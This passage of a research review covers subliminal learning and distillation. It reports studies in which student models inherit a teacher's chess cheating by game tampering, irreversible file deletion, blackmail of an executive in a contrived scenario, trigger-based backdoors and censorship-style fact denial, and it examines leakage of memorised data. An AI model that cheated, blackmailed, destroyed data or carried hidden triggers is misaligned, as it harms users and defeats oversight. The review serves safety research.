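A system prompt can give a model a liking for owls, but Dubiński and colleagues tried a range of prompts and none came close to producing the same skills. The best prompt for letter counting raised accuracy to 29.8%. For the random network, a prompt describing its exact layout led to errors more than twice as large as those from always giving the average. With 128 worked examples in the prompt, the errors fell to about the same level as always giving the average.

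They then tested the explanation proposed in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, that a student mainly copies a single vector. They trained a steering vector for each task directly on labelled examples, which the students never saw, and added it at one layer, on the last token of the question. The table compares these vectors with the best students.

| Test | Student | Steering vector |
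|---|---|---|
| Random network, ordinary inputs (R²) | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Random network, 0.5 added to every input (R²) | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Random network, inputs spelled out as words (R²) | 0.16 | −0.13 |
| Letter counts from 0 to 10 (accuracy) | 59.8% | 48.8% |
| Letter counts from 11 to 15 (accuracy) | 11.1% | 0.0% |

A fixed vector did surprisingly well on ordinary inputs. It is the same for every question, but later layers combine it with the question, so its effect on the answer can vary. Outside the range of the training examples, the vector lost most or all of the skill, while the student kept a good part of it. The student scored only 11.1% on high letter counts, but the untrained model scored 0.1%, and the teacher's training had included no count above 10.

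The simplest version of the single-vector account therefore doesn't cover these skills, though a weaker version might. The experiments that support the account added the student's vector at every layer, and nobody has tried that with these skills. Some of the gap may also come from how the researchers made the vectors, because fitting a vector directly to whole-number inputs favours solutions that work only on whole numbers.

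### Cheating and destructive actions

Many behaviours that worry safety researchers are ones a model is already capable of but usually doesn't show. Dubiński and colleagues tested one of these in a chess environment where the model can beat its opponent only by tampering with the game. Untrained Qwen3.6-27B cheated or tried to in 10.9% of games. The teacher tried to cheat in every game and won 90.6% of them.

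Three students trained on 100,000 of the teacher's number lists, using soft labels that covered only the tokens found in such lists. They cheated or tried to in 62.5%, 62.5% and 50.0% of games, an average of 58.3%, and won 43.2%. Students of teachers without the tendency cheated in at most 7.3% of games, so training on numbers doesn't cause cheating by itself. Each student played only 64 games, but the difference is far larger than the resulting margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way.

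*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (Dang, Xie and Younis, 2026) used sampled tokens and training data that looks more like real work. The teacher preferred deleting files and accounts to safer options such as archiving them. It wrote short plans for harmless office tasks, and a filter discarded every plan that contained a destructive word or named a destructive tool. This left an average of only 145 plans for each student.

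The students then worked through ambiguous tasks in a simulated system that carried out their commands. They irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of episodes, compared with 6.4% for the untrained model. The most informative comparison is with students whose teacher had learned the same tasks in the same format but with reversible actions. Those students destroyed something in 11.2% of episodes.

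In a simpler test, the model only had to name its first action. Even students of the control teacher, which was trained on random harmless tasks, chose a destructive action 16.4% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the untrained model. The teachers wrote much shorter plans than the original model, and the students had learned to act at once instead of looking around first. Without the controls, the researchers would have attributed this effect to the hidden preference.

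The results also varied greatly from run to run. In the simpler test, three students made by the same procedure chose a destructive action first in 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8% of trials. Students mostly still obeyed explicit prohibitions, and they nearly always obeyed when told not to delete something.

### Rules that depend on a trigger

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. Someone who tests the model without the trigger will see nothing wrong. To inherit a backdoor, a student has to learn both the trigger and the behaviour, even though its training data contains neither.

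The first attempts to transmit a backdoor failed. *Can you transfer a backdoor with subliminal learning*, an informal experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, used a teacher that talked about owls when the prompt began with "mango". Its students mentioned owls more often than control students did, whether or not the prompt contained the trigger. The teacher had sometimes talked about owls without the trigger too, so it may have passed on a general preference for owls. Dang and colleagues trained a teacher to act destructively only after a trigger phrase, but its students did not inherit this behaviour. That teacher was also less consistent than their main one.

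Mansurov and colleagues trained students on outputs from teachers that refused almost every request containing a trigger and answered normally otherwise. Students trained on sampled tokens refused at most 5.5% of triggered requests, about the same as untrained models, but students trained on soft labels for ordinary prose refused up to 85.5%. In the 85.5% case, the trigger was made of words that were common in the training text, so the student had probably seen parts of it.

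They conclude that sampled text does not transmit the backdoor at all. That conclusion is too strong, because they trained all of the students' weights on only 3,000 examples. Under similar conditions, students rarely pick up even a preference for a favourite animal from number lists.

Dubiński and colleagues used far more data. They taught Qwen3.5-9B to answer in French when the prompt gave a woman's name and in English otherwise, then had this teacher write lists of numbers. They dropped lists that the untrained model would have given anyway and kept the half of the remainder most characteristic of the teacher, about 90,000 lists. This selection probably strengthened the signal.

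The students trained only on soft labels for number tokens. They answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name and never on prompts with a man's name or no name. The pattern also held for women's names the teacher hadn't trained on (20.2%) and for a new phrasing of the prompt (17.3%), so the students had learned something about women's names in general from lists of numbers.

The effect depends heavily on the details of training. When the researchers again limited LoRA to the attention layers, the three students gave French answers 15.0%, 16.8% and 38.8% of the time. When the researchers applied LoRA at the same rank to all layers, the share of French answers never exceeded 1%.

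The rule also passed through sampled tokens, but the researchers needed 4.5 million lists, 50 times as many as with soft labels. The student first answered a prompt with a woman's name in French only after about 3.4 million examples. It answered 17.0% of such prompts in French at its best checkpoint and 8.5% at the last one. This was a single run with a different teacher, so the factor of 50 is only a rough guide to how much more information soft labels carry.

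Even so, it limits what the earlier failures show. A developer who trains on a few thousand sampled outputs probably faces little risk from a hidden conditional rule. But large laboratories work with millions of outputs and often use soft labels, conditions the negative results don't cover.

### Related traits in place of the teacher's own

Students often acquire something close to the teacher's trait instead of the trait itself. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* measures this with sets of 30 animals, cities or colours, recording for each teacher how much the student's log-probability rose for each of the 30 answers. When the teacher loved emerald, for instance, the student's log-probability rose more for "green" than for "emerald".

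Across five models and several kinds of carrier data, the teacher's own answer gained the most in 24.7% of 900 cases, compared with the 3.3% expected by chance with 30 possible answers. Some other answer gained more in the remaining 75.3%. In 56.4% of cases, an answer from the same group as the teacher's, such as another shade of the same colour, gained more than the teacher's own.

After 50 training steps, the student of a teacher with a preference for vermilion showed similar gains over a control student for red, crimson, scarlet and vermilion. By the end of training, the gain in log-probability was 10.89 for red, 6.21 for scarlet and only 0.16 for vermilion. This made "red" about 50,000 times as probable as in the control, and "vermilion" less than 1.2 times as probable. An auditor who asked only about vermilion would have concluded that no preference had been transmitted.

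Real models have many traits at once, which can interfere with one another. When the researchers gave teachers two favourite colours whose prompts shifted the model's activations in opposing directions, 58% of the students ended up above the control for one colour and below it for the other. For colours with similar effects, the figure was 22%.

Exact wording passes even less well than exact traits. Mansurov and colleagues trained their teachers to refuse with one fixed sentence. Their students refused with different wording and never produced that sentence, even in the condition where they refused 85.5% of triggered requests. A student can therefore inherit a behaviour without the specific text the teacher had memorised, which suggests that extracting a memorised fact this way may be difficult.

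In *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models*, a teacher's preference for pictures of pandas passed partly to its student through numbers. Teachers looked at pictures of coloured shapes, counted the shapes and wrote numbers from a range set by the count. The panda teacher's student and a control student trained on the same pictures, and only the numbers differed. When choosing among photographs of six animals, the panda teacher's student picked the panda 40.4% of the time and the control student 30.5%.

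The researchers also asked the models to explain their choices, and removed animal names from the explanations. On the 334 questions where the teacher and both students chose the same picture, the panda teacher's student shared more words with the teacher than the control student did (scores of 14.5 and 8.8 out of 100). The overlap is small, but the choice of picture can't explain it. Preferences for facial features such as beards and hats passed only weakly, by 1.3 to 3.5 percentage points, and some of these differences could be chance.

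### Pictures and answer letters

A trait that a language model learns from numbers can also affect an image generator that uses the model to read users' requests. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* replaced only the language model in the generator Qwen-Image, using students trained on number lists. With the request "A spotted animal.", a leopard teacher's student raised the share of leopards by 9.4 percentage points. Cat students raised the share of cats by 8.9 points with the request "My favorite cute creature."

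Favourite colours, art styles and patterns had almost no effect on the pictures, although they had also changed the students' internal representations of images. The researchers traced this to how the generator processes a request. The colour of a dress depends mainly on the token "dress", while the choice of animal depends on the whole request. A student's change is small at each token but present at all of them, so it can affect the choice of animal but not a colour.

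As with text, the students picked up the topic more than the attitude. Students of a teacher that hated cats also made the generator draw more cats, though the increase was about half as large as for students of a cat-loving teacher.

*Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* reports that a bias with no meaning, a preference for a particular answer letter in multiple-choice questions, was also transmitted in seven of eight models. The effects ranged from about 10 percentage points to less than 0.2, and the smallest are too weak to matter in practice. In Qwen2.5-7B, masking the divergence tokens cut the effect to a quarter of its size, leaving a shift within the noise.

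Phi-3-medium's student didn't choose the teacher's letter more often, yet the researchers found a clear representation of the bias in the student's activations and could use it to control its answers. In some of the cases where a trait seemed not to transmit, the student may therefore have acquired it without showing it.

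## Traits that pass between unrelated base models

Number lists rarely carry a preference from one model family to another. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* tested preferences for cats, dogs and tigers, and Qwen students of OLMo teachers named each animal less often than untrained Qwen did. Ordinary prose carries traits between families better. A student trained on another model's answers to everyday requests can pick up some of that model's habits, even when the two have different base models and a filter has removed the answers that show those habits. This is probably a different process from the one in the owl experiments, because any language model can learn from the meaning in prose.

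### Three habits of Gemini

Developers who find a bad habit in a model often try to remove it by deleting the fine-tuning examples that show it. Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that this works surprisingly poorly, and in June 2026 it published a study of why. The team looked at three habits of Gemini 3 Flash, which it calls hereditary traits:

- Negative emotion: the researchers repeatedly tell the model that it is wrong, and a second model rates the emotion in its replies from 0 to 10.
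- Date confusion: the model summarises documents dated 2026, and the researchers count how often it doubts that the year is really 2026.
- Blackmail: in a contrived scenario, a model handling a company's email learns of an executive's affair and can use it as leverage.

The researchers fine-tuned the Gemini 3 Flash base model on 10,000 random prompts from the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, changing only the source of the answers between runs. One set of answers came from Olmo's own training data and was written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 wrote the others.

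Date confusion and blackmail persisted when the student trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers, but not when it trained on Olmo's. Students trained on Kimi's and GLM's answers also had scores that broadly followed their teachers'. Every student saw the same prompts, so the answers must have caused the difference.

Olmo almost never noticed the opportunity for blackmail, so its good record may only reflect a lack of ability. Lack of ability doesn't explain the behavior of the Gemini student trained on Olmo's answers, which noticed the opportunity only slightly less often than the other students but was the least likely to use it.

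Students showed less negative emotion when the team switched from Gemini's usual prompts to Olmo's, and with Olmo's prompts the choice of teacher made little difference. A Gemini student also showed more negative emotion than an Olmo student trained on the same data, so some of it may come from Gemini's pretraining.

### Deleting answers and replacing them

The team then looked for the prompts that mattered most. Of the 10,000 prompts, 734 had an answer from Gemini or Olmo that mentioned a date, and 540 had one that involved role-play. The student showed date confusion when it trained on Gemini's answers to the date prompts and Olmo's answers to everything else, but not when the team swapped the two sources. The role-play prompts had the same effect on blackmail.

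Deleting the 540 role-play prompts, however, had almost no effect. The student still trains on the other 9,460 Gemini answers and, with no examples of another way to handle role-play, can generalise from them. Having another model answer the 540 prompts instead gives the student direct examples of different behaviour. Gemini's role-play answers were therefore enough to produce the blackmail, but they weren't its only source.

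The researchers think that Gemini blackmails because it readily plays roles, and that a student that learns to play roles also learns to blackmail. Other small sets of answers also increased blackmail, including Gemini's answers to just 89 prompts from a safety dataset, all of which Gemini or Olmo had refused. Only the date prompts had a strong effect on date confusion. Date confusion also rose smoothly as the researchers randomly replaced more of Olmo's answers with Gemini's, whereas a smaller share of Gemini's answers was enough for blackmail.

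### Why the team doubts that this is subliminal learning

Google DeepMind doubts that subliminal learning explains these results, mainly because Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro started from different weights. The team also expected subliminal learning to copy a teacher's traits more directly. But students had less date confusion than their teachers and blackmailed more often, and their negative emotion barely depended on the teacher.

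The difference in starting weights is good evidence, though less conclusive than it seemed in June. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* has since shown that number lists can pass preferences between models with different starting weights, though the gains were usually small. It would be surprising if the same weak effect made a model blackmail people after training on 10,000 ordinary answers. But two Gemini models may have similar pretraining data, so they are a less demanding test than models from different companies.

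Uneven transfer is weaker evidence, because it is common in subliminal learning too, even between copies of the same model.

### A replication across companies

In July 2026, a researcher repeated the study with open models from different companies, using 20,000 prompts of the same kind. The teacher for negative emotion was Google's Gemma 3 27B, which often expresses distress when users tell it that it is wrong. The student was a Qwen base model with 9 billion parameters. A judge model first removed every prompt or answer with any sign of negative emotion, about 5% of the data.

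The student still became more distressed than one trained on a Llama model's answers. One reply included "I am losing my mind". Its emotion was much weaker than its teacher's, though, and mostly mild, with many scores of 1 or 2 out of 10. Combining several passes of the judge removed twice as many examples but lowered the average score only from 0.68 to 0.63, which is within the variation between runs.

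This differs from the Gemini result, where the student's negative emotion did not depend on the teacher's. The difference could come from the replication's setup, which used an especially emotional teacher and a student from another family, or from the Gemini student, which may already have had the tendency from pretraining.

For blackmail, the teacher was Gemma 4 31B, which blackmails almost every time in the scenario. The student was Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, an already chat-trained model with 120 billion parameters. Its blackmail rate rose from 4.7% to about 26% (21% to 31% across three training runs). Deleting the 844 role-play prompts left the rate at 26%. Replacing the answers to those prompts with a Qwen chat model's answers cut it to 8.7%, still above the Qwen model's own rate of 2%.

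The third trait was denial of facts that the Chinese government disputes or censors, such as those about Tiananmen Square and the Uyghurs. The teacher, Qwen3.5-9B, denied about 44% of the documented facts in a set of 90 questions. A classifier flagged only 4 of the teacher's 20,000 training answers as related to sensitive Chinese topics. The researcher removed those 4, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama student trained on the rest still denied about 35% of the facts, compared with 1% for the Llama base model before this training.

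The 1% baseline may be too low, because a base model with no chat training often fails to answer questions properly. A better comparison adds 660 questions about China to the training data. The student denied about 5% of the facts when Gemma answered those questions honestly, and 48% when Qwen answered them. As with blackmail, a small number of answers from another model had a much larger effect than deletion.

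### Traits that did not pass

The same method failed in other pairs. The Qwen base student trained on Gemma's answers but never blackmailed in more than 1% of trials. A small Llama student reached about 3%, but it often wrote gibberish in the scenario, so its low rate is weak evidence of its inclinations. The researcher considered whether Nemotron had picked up blackmail because its earlier chat training made it better at using tools, but the Qwen student also engaged with the scenario and used tools about as inconsistently as Nemotron did.

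Chinese censorship also failed to transfer in a test by CTGT, a San Francisco company that distilled DeepSeek V4 Flash into a model for financial reasoning. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reports that the DeepSeek model claimed there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps, while the distilled model said the evidence showed that the state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". CTGT used 152 pairs of prompts, each with one question about China and a similar one that didn't mention it. Models from four laboratories judged the answers.

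The study tested a single pair of models and doesn't establish why the censorship didn't pass to the student. The Llama student in the replication had no assistant training before it was trained on Qwen's answers, so it may have learned from them how an assistant discusses politics. The subject of the training data may also matter, because answers about option prices contain less information about a model's politics than answers to a broad range of requests. A developer can't assume either way whether a student of a censored model will be censored.

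### A disposition carried by correct answers

These teachers differ in many ways, so their answers may differ in content as well as style. *Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026) controlled for this by making two teachers from one model, Qwen3-32B. Using 22 short scenarios, Tang and Yen trained one teacher to accept a risk of harm to people when it helps to reach a goal, and the other to avoid it. Both teachers then answered the same science and reasoning questions. Tang and Yen kept only the correct answers, and the data contained no harmful requests or refusals.

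They trained three students on each set: Qwen2.5-7B, Ministral-8B and IBM's Granite-4.1-8B. In a separate test of business decisions, all three avoided harm more often when their teacher did. Qwen2.5-7B avoided harm 58.7% of the time with the harm-avoiding teacher and 31.0% of the time with the harm-accepting one.

About 2% of the tokens in the answers were divergence tokens. The researchers retrained two of the students so that they didn't learn from those tokens. The table shows the gap in harm avoidance, in percentage points, between students of the two teachers.

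| Student | All tokens | Random tokens left out | Divergence tokens left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.7 | 27.1 | 19.6 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 23.5 | 26.1 | 9.5 |

The divergence tokens mattered far more than a random selection of the same size, but much of the gap remained without them. The gap also persisted when another model paraphrased the answers, though this was a fairly weak test. In the one rewrite that Tang and Yen examined closely, over 90% of the words at divergence positions still appeared somewhere in the new text.

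They also replaced half of the harm-accepting teacher's answers with answers from the original Qwen3-32B. This raised the Qwen2.5-7B student's harm avoidance from 31.0% to 47.4%, about the same as if all the answers had come from the original model. Granite needed a larger share of the original model's answers for a similar effect.

Students of the two teachers showed no consistent difference in how often they complied with harmful requests, so the effect was narrower than a general change in safety. Transfer was weaker when the researchers made the teachers from a Mistral model, and in that case Granite showed almost none.

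### Signals without meaning

The simplest explanation would be that subliminal learning also works between unrelated models, but less well. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for this in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*. They told a Qwen teacher that it was a different model, such as GPT or Claude, and had it write tightly restricted text on unrelated tasks, with all model names removed. They then trained a Gemma student on this text. For each of five assigned identities, the student came to rank that identity above the others after 20,000 to 100,000 examples.

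The control students trained on text from the same Qwen model without the false identity, so Qwen's ordinary style can't explain the result. Animal and plant preferences also passed between model families in these experiments, but the effects were weaker and noisier than within a family.

Some signal without obvious meaning can therefore pass between unrelated models, but such a signal does not easily explain the Gemini results. Replacing the answers to date prompts removed date confusion, even though a purely non-semantic signal should be spread across answers on every subject. The deletion and random replacement tests do suggest that the rest of the data carries part of the trait, but the prompts with the strongest effect had an understandable connection to it.

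### Faint traces of meaning

Another possibility is that the filtered answers still contain weak hints of the trait. An answer can be slightly more apologetic than usual without expressing despair, and a model trained on thousands of such answers may become gloomier in general. In the replication, 93% of the additional examples that the stricter filter removed never scored above 2 out of 10, so many examples were borderline. The hints could also concern a related habit, as role-play did for blackmail. For example, the Llama student's denials might come from Qwen's answers about politics in general, which a filter for Chinese topics would miss.

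Two models trained on similar text will both associate apologies with distress, but there is no reason to expect them to share an association between owls and 087. This would help explain why prose can transfer traits between different models when numbers mostly fail to. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites earlier work suggesting that most of Cloud and colleagues' attempts at such transfer failed partly because they used numbers.

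Between copies of the same model, by contrast, the meaning of the text seems to matter little. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, paraphrases of sentences that contradicted the teacher's preference for dolphins raised the student's preference for them by 18.1 percentage points, compared with 19.1 for paraphrases of unrelated sentences. If faint traces of meaning in the text carry traits between unrelated models, contradictory text should work much less well between those models, so repeating this test across model families would help distinguish between the explanations.

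*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* notes that data-poisoning research also reports preferences passing between model families through filtered text. There is a dispute over whether the filters removed all meaning related to those preferences.

The faint-meaning explanation is hard to disprove, because whenever a trait survives a filter, someone can say that the filter missed something. The explanation is more convincing when researchers can name the hint in advance and show that changing it changes the trait, as Google DeepMind did by guessing that dates and role-play might matter.

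### Inferring a whole persona

A student might also treat its training data as evidence about what kind of assistant it is supposed to be. During pretraining, a model reads text by many kinds of writers and learns which habits go together. Fine-tuning then makes one kind of writer, or persona, more likely, and the student takes on that persona's other habits.

An idealised calculation shows why deletion would then fail. Suppose that persona A blackmails and persona B doesn't, and that each of 1,000 harmless answers is 1% more probable under A. Together they favour A by a factor of 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000. Deleting 100 of them still leaves a factor of about 7,700. But if the 100 deleted answers are replaced by ones that are 10% less probable under A, the total becomes 1.01⁹⁰⁰ × 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.2, which favours B by five to one. (Real training doesn't follow this rule exactly, and a model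 can mix personas.)

*Model self identification could be subliminally transferred* provides the clearest evidence. The study trained models on 1,000 answers to everyday questions, after removing any that named a model or laboratory. Olmo 3 32B identified itself as Claude in 52.8% of its answers after training on Claude Sonnet 4's answers, compared with 2.8% after training on answers by people. The effect was generally stronger in models with more recent pretraining data, which contains more AI-written text. Rewriting the Claude answers in a crude "caveman" style nearly eliminated the effect in two of three models and cut it by more than half in the third. The study ran each experiment only once, but these differences are large.

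Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, found further support in Olmo 3 7B. They scored about 25,000 fine-tuning examples for their likely influence on habits such as presenting both sides of an argument, then deleted the top 10% or 25%. This rarely worked better than deleting examples at random, except for refusals. Poor detection alone doesn't explain the result, because in a test with 6,000 pieces of risky financial advice mixed into ordinary conversations, deleting the 6,000 examples a judge model ranked highest cut misaligned answers from 18.7% to zero.

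Training only on coding problems also brought out several of the habits, including a tendency to give politically liberal answers. Rosser and Lee think Olmo had already learned these habits as part of an assistant persona, because a late stage of its pretraining included reasoning and instruction data. If so, almost any fine-tuning would bring them out. This explains habits common to many assistants better than habits specific to one teacher.

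A persona's traits can transfer separately, however. The three Gemini traits responded differently to the same changes, which led Google DeepMind to doubt that a single "Gemini-ness" controls them all. In the replication, removing every answer that mentioned Gemma or Google stopped the Qwen student from identifying as Gemma but did not reduce its distress. Identity can also transfer without other traits. In the identity experiments, a large Qwen model claimed to be Claude in 40.3% of answers, yet it still called Taiwan an inalienable part of China every time, which Claude did not.

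For ordinary prose, the evidence best supports a mixture of faint meaning and persona inference, with a smaller contribution from signals without meaning. Faint meaning and persona inference both rely heavily on what the student already knows. In the identity experiments, students mostly named older, better-known models from the teacher's family instead of the teacher, presumably because those names were more common in their pretraining data. A student could pick up a research model's habits in the same way, but it could not learn an unpublished learning rate this way, because its pretraining data would not contain the number.

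## Whether memorised facts can be transmitted

A student model could learn a memorised fact, such as an unpublished learning rate, only through the teacher's outputs. *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data* (Behrens and Zdeborová, 2025) showed that soft labels can carry memorised information. Students correctly gave answers that the teacher had memorised but they had never seen, even though the answers followed no pattern. However, the students were trained on the same kind of questions they were tested on. There is still no good evidence that an arbitrary fact can pass through text about something else.

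### Labels that follow no rule

The simplest experiment used points on a plane, each with a random label from three classes. A teacher network with 100 hidden units learned every label, which it could do only by memorising them. Behrens and Zdeborová then trained students on 60% of the points and tested them on the other 40%. Students trained on plain labels got about 30% of the held-out points right, roughly what guessing would give. Students trained on the teacher's soft labels got about 50%. With 20 classes and a larger network, students got about 6% right with plain labels and 66% with soft labels.

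A soft label helps because it describes the area around a point as well as the point itself. If the teacher gives a point 60% for red and 39% for blue, there is probably a blue region nearby, which may exist only because the teacher fit a blue point there. A student can reproduce part of that region without seeing that blue point.

The researchers ran a similar test on GPT-2, a small language model from OpenAI. The facts were 6,000 sequences of three random numbers, each sequence paired at random with one of 1,000 classes. A GPT-2 teacher memorised the list, and GPT-2 students trained on its soft labels for part of the list.

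| Share of the list the student saw | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|
| 20% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 52.4% |
| 80% | 65.2% |

The student that saw 1,200 of the facts could supply about 1,000 of the 4,800 it had never seen. Guessing would be right 0.1% of the time. No student recovered the whole list.

In tests on a network with 100 classes, the student learned to recognise a class largely from the soft labels of other classes' examples. It still recognised a class in the held-out data after the researchers deleted every training example of that class. Its accuracy on the class fell sharply when they instead kept those examples but set the class's probability to zero in the soft labels of all other classes' examples. Hinton and colleagues' student had likewise learned to recognise 3s from soft labels for other digits.

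Removing just the lowest of the 100 probabilities in each label also greatly reduced the performance of students that would otherwise have matched their teacher. Behrens and Zdeborová suspect that the common practice of keeping only the teacher's top few probabilities would prevent this kind of leakage. It isn't a dependable safeguard, though, because Dubiński and colleagues kept only the top 32 and their student still learned part of a random network's function.

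### How enough probabilities determine the whole teacher

A student can sometimes recover everything the teacher memorised, because the same weights produce all of the teacher's answers. If the soft labels determine those weights, which is called identification, they also determine the teacher's answers to questions the student never saw.

For example, a teacher might have two weights, w₁ and w₂, and score an input (x, y) as w₁x + w₂y. It answers A if the score is positive and B if it is negative, and it assigns A a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−score)). Anyone who knows this probability can calculate the score.

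Suppose the teacher's soft labels give A a probability of 73.1% for the input (1, 1) and 98.2% for (2, 1). The scores are then 1 and 4, so

w₁ + w₂ = 1

2w₁ + w₂ = 4

and the weights must be (3, −2). The student can now work out that the score for (1, 2) is −1, which means the teacher's answer is B. With plain labels, it would have known only that both answers were A. The weights (1, 1) fit those labels equally well but give the wrong answer for (1, 2).

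A linear teacher with d weights takes about d soft labels to identify. By a theorem of Thomas Cover, it can memorise at most about 2d random labels when d is large. If the teacher memorises n labels and the student sees a fraction ρ of them, full recovery needs

d/ρ ≤ n ≤ 2d

so the student has to see more than half of the data. In the experiments d was 1,600. For a student that saw 80% of the data, the formula puts the threshold at 2,000 labels, of which the student sees 1,600 and can calculate the other 400. Held-out accuracy did reach 99% very close to that point, at about 2,016 labels. With somewhat fewer labels, students still beat guessing but made mistakes.

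Identifying the teacher is easier with more classes, because each soft label contains more numbers. With c classes, about d soft labels are still enough, while the number of random labels the teacher can memorise grows roughly as cd/log c. Soft labels for a small fraction of the memorised examples could therefore be enough to recover the rest. The abstract of the ICLR 2026 version of *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data* links this full recovery to linear classifiers and networks with a single hidden layer.

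Networks with a hidden layer can leak memorised labels in two ways. The student may memorise the soft labels it sees, which lets it predict some of the held-out labels, or it may learn to match the teacher's whole function, which lets it predict all of them. When the teacher had memorised 25,000 labels, the student's held-out accuracy rose steadily with the share of labels it saw. When the teacher had memorised 100,000, the student's share eventually became too large to memorise, and its training accuracy began to fall. Once the share was large enough, its accuracy on both the training and held-out labels jumped to 100%. Weak leakage from a small sample therefore doesn't show that leakage from a larger one would also be weak.

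Temperature, the number that flattens or sharpens the teacher's probabilities, strongly affects how much information leaks. Near zero, soft labels turn into plain labels, and at extremely high temperatures they become uniform, so either extreme destroys the information. Within the useful range, more information leaked at higher temperatures.

An experiment with a small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, separates memorised answers from a general skill. The task is to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. The teacher trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Networks usually memorise such answers long before they learn to add, so the researchers stopped one teacher at the memorising stage.

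At a temperature of 10, this teacher's students did much better on held-out pairs the teacher had memorised than on pairs it hadn't been trained on. With enough training pairs, they got all the memorised pairs right but still could not add. At a temperature of 0.1, what the teacher had memorised had no influence on the students. With enough pairs, these students learned to add, which their teacher couldn't do.

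### Whether the models need the same starting weights

Identification works through the teacher's answers, so the student doesn't need to start from the teacher's weights. In the linear experiments, Behrens and Zdeborová varied the starting weights and calculated the student's weights directly from the teacher's scores. They also trained students with 100 to 2,000 hidden units on the outputs of a teacher with 500. Networks of different widths can't share starting weights, yet memorised labels still leaked, most strongly to students somewhat narrower than the teacher.

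What happens in language models is less clear. The GPT-2 teacher and students all started from the same pretrained model, and the researchers did not try a different one. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* found that soft labels can pass preferences between unrelated models, but a preference is much simpler than a list of random facts.

### Memorised text in larger models

Random number sequences are an artificial test. Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary web text in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* and found that the student picked up much less of what the teacher had memorised. They fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter Pythia teacher on a million passages, then trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia student on the teacher's soft labels for the same passages. They counted a passage as memorised if a model, given 50 tokens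 of it, reproduced the next 50 exactly.

The teacher had memorised 1,955 passages that a model of the student's size did not memorise through ordinary training. The student reproduced only 18 of these, even though it had trained on all of them. Another student, trained on text sampled from the teacher, reproduced 50. That is probably ordinary leakage, because the researchers had the teacher continue the opening of each passage, so it would have written out the ones it had memorised.

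A further test was similar to Behrens and Zdeborová's. The first student had memorised 706 passages, nearly all of which the teacher had memorised too. The researchers removed those passages and trained a new student on the teacher's soft labels for the rest, nearly a million passages from the same source. The new student memorised four passages, none of them among the 706.

This is the best evidence that memorised text does not easily leak through other text, but it has limits. The teacher and student came from different base models. The test also counted only exact matches over 50 tokens, so it would miss a passage that became far more probable but was not reproduced exactly. It would also miss a secret learning rate, which is only a few tokens long.

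Borkar and colleagues found that higher temperatures reduced memorisation, while Behrens and Zdeborová found that they increased leakage. Both can be true because higher temperatures flatten the soft labels. A flatter label trains the student less strongly to reproduce the exact words of the training text, but gives it more information about the teacher's other answers.

A competitor might also want to confirm a guess about what a model was trained on. In *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tested whether a student's predictions reveal which examples its teacher was trained on. In one case, they used only the student's predictions for ten other photos to tell whether the teacher had been trained on a particular photo of a red parrot. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Two of the ten photos showed birds. The others had similar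 red colours, which the teacher had learned to associate with birds from the parrot photo.

One training example can therefore leave a trace in answers about other things, although the leakage was strongest when the teacher's and student's data were similar. For trade secrets, an attack like this could reveal which of several plausible methods a laboratory uses, but it gives only a yes or no for each candidate, so the attacker must already know the candidates. It also requires many comparison models, some trained on the example and some not, which would be very expensive at the scale of a leading commercial model.

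In *Leaky Students*, Lu, Patterson and colleagues (2026) found a similar leak in on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies probabilities for it. They gave confidential records only to the teacher, but the student's newly written answers could still reveal which records the teacher had seen, even when the student's loss on fixed reference answers showed very little. An auditor who checks only the reference answers could miss the leak.

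### From related questions to unrelated text

In Behrens and Zdeborová's experiments, the training inputs come from the same distribution as the held-out facts. The GPT-2 student learned about some number sequences by training on others, with the same 1,000 possible answers. A laboratory would face a comparable leak if someone deleted a fifth of the rows from a table of experimental settings and a student recovered them by training on the teacher's probabilities for the rest. Recovering a secret from code for an unrelated project would be much harder.

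A large model's soft labels may contain enough numbers to identify its weights. DeepSeek's larger V4 model has 1.6 trillion weights and calculates each token's logits from a vector of 7,168 numbers. Full soft labels for about 220 million tokens would therefore contain as many independent numbers as the model has weights, and developers train on far more tokens. But nobody knows how to solve for the weights of a deep network as one can for a linear one, and ordinary training uses no such method.

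In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), who also helped develop the log-linearity theory, give some reason to think that unrelated outputs can reveal a lot. They found that a model's logits after one prompt are approximately a weighted sum of its logits after other prompts, even when the other prompts are nonsense made by shuffling tokens. For 50 target prompts, they generated 15-token continuations from OLMo-1B by running the model only on nonsense prompts. The text generally reflected the target prompt, and the token probabilities computed this way were closer to the model's own than those of an earlier version of the model were.

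However, they had to run the model on the target prompt to find the right weights for the sum. For a secret, that would mean asking the teacher about it. They suggest taking the weights from another model instead, since different models show similar relationships between prompts, but leave this for future work. A model that had never seen the secret might give the wrong weights for the question about it. The approximation is also good only on average, and a single memorised number has almost no effect on an average over thousands of prompts.

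### An upper limit on what sampled text reveals

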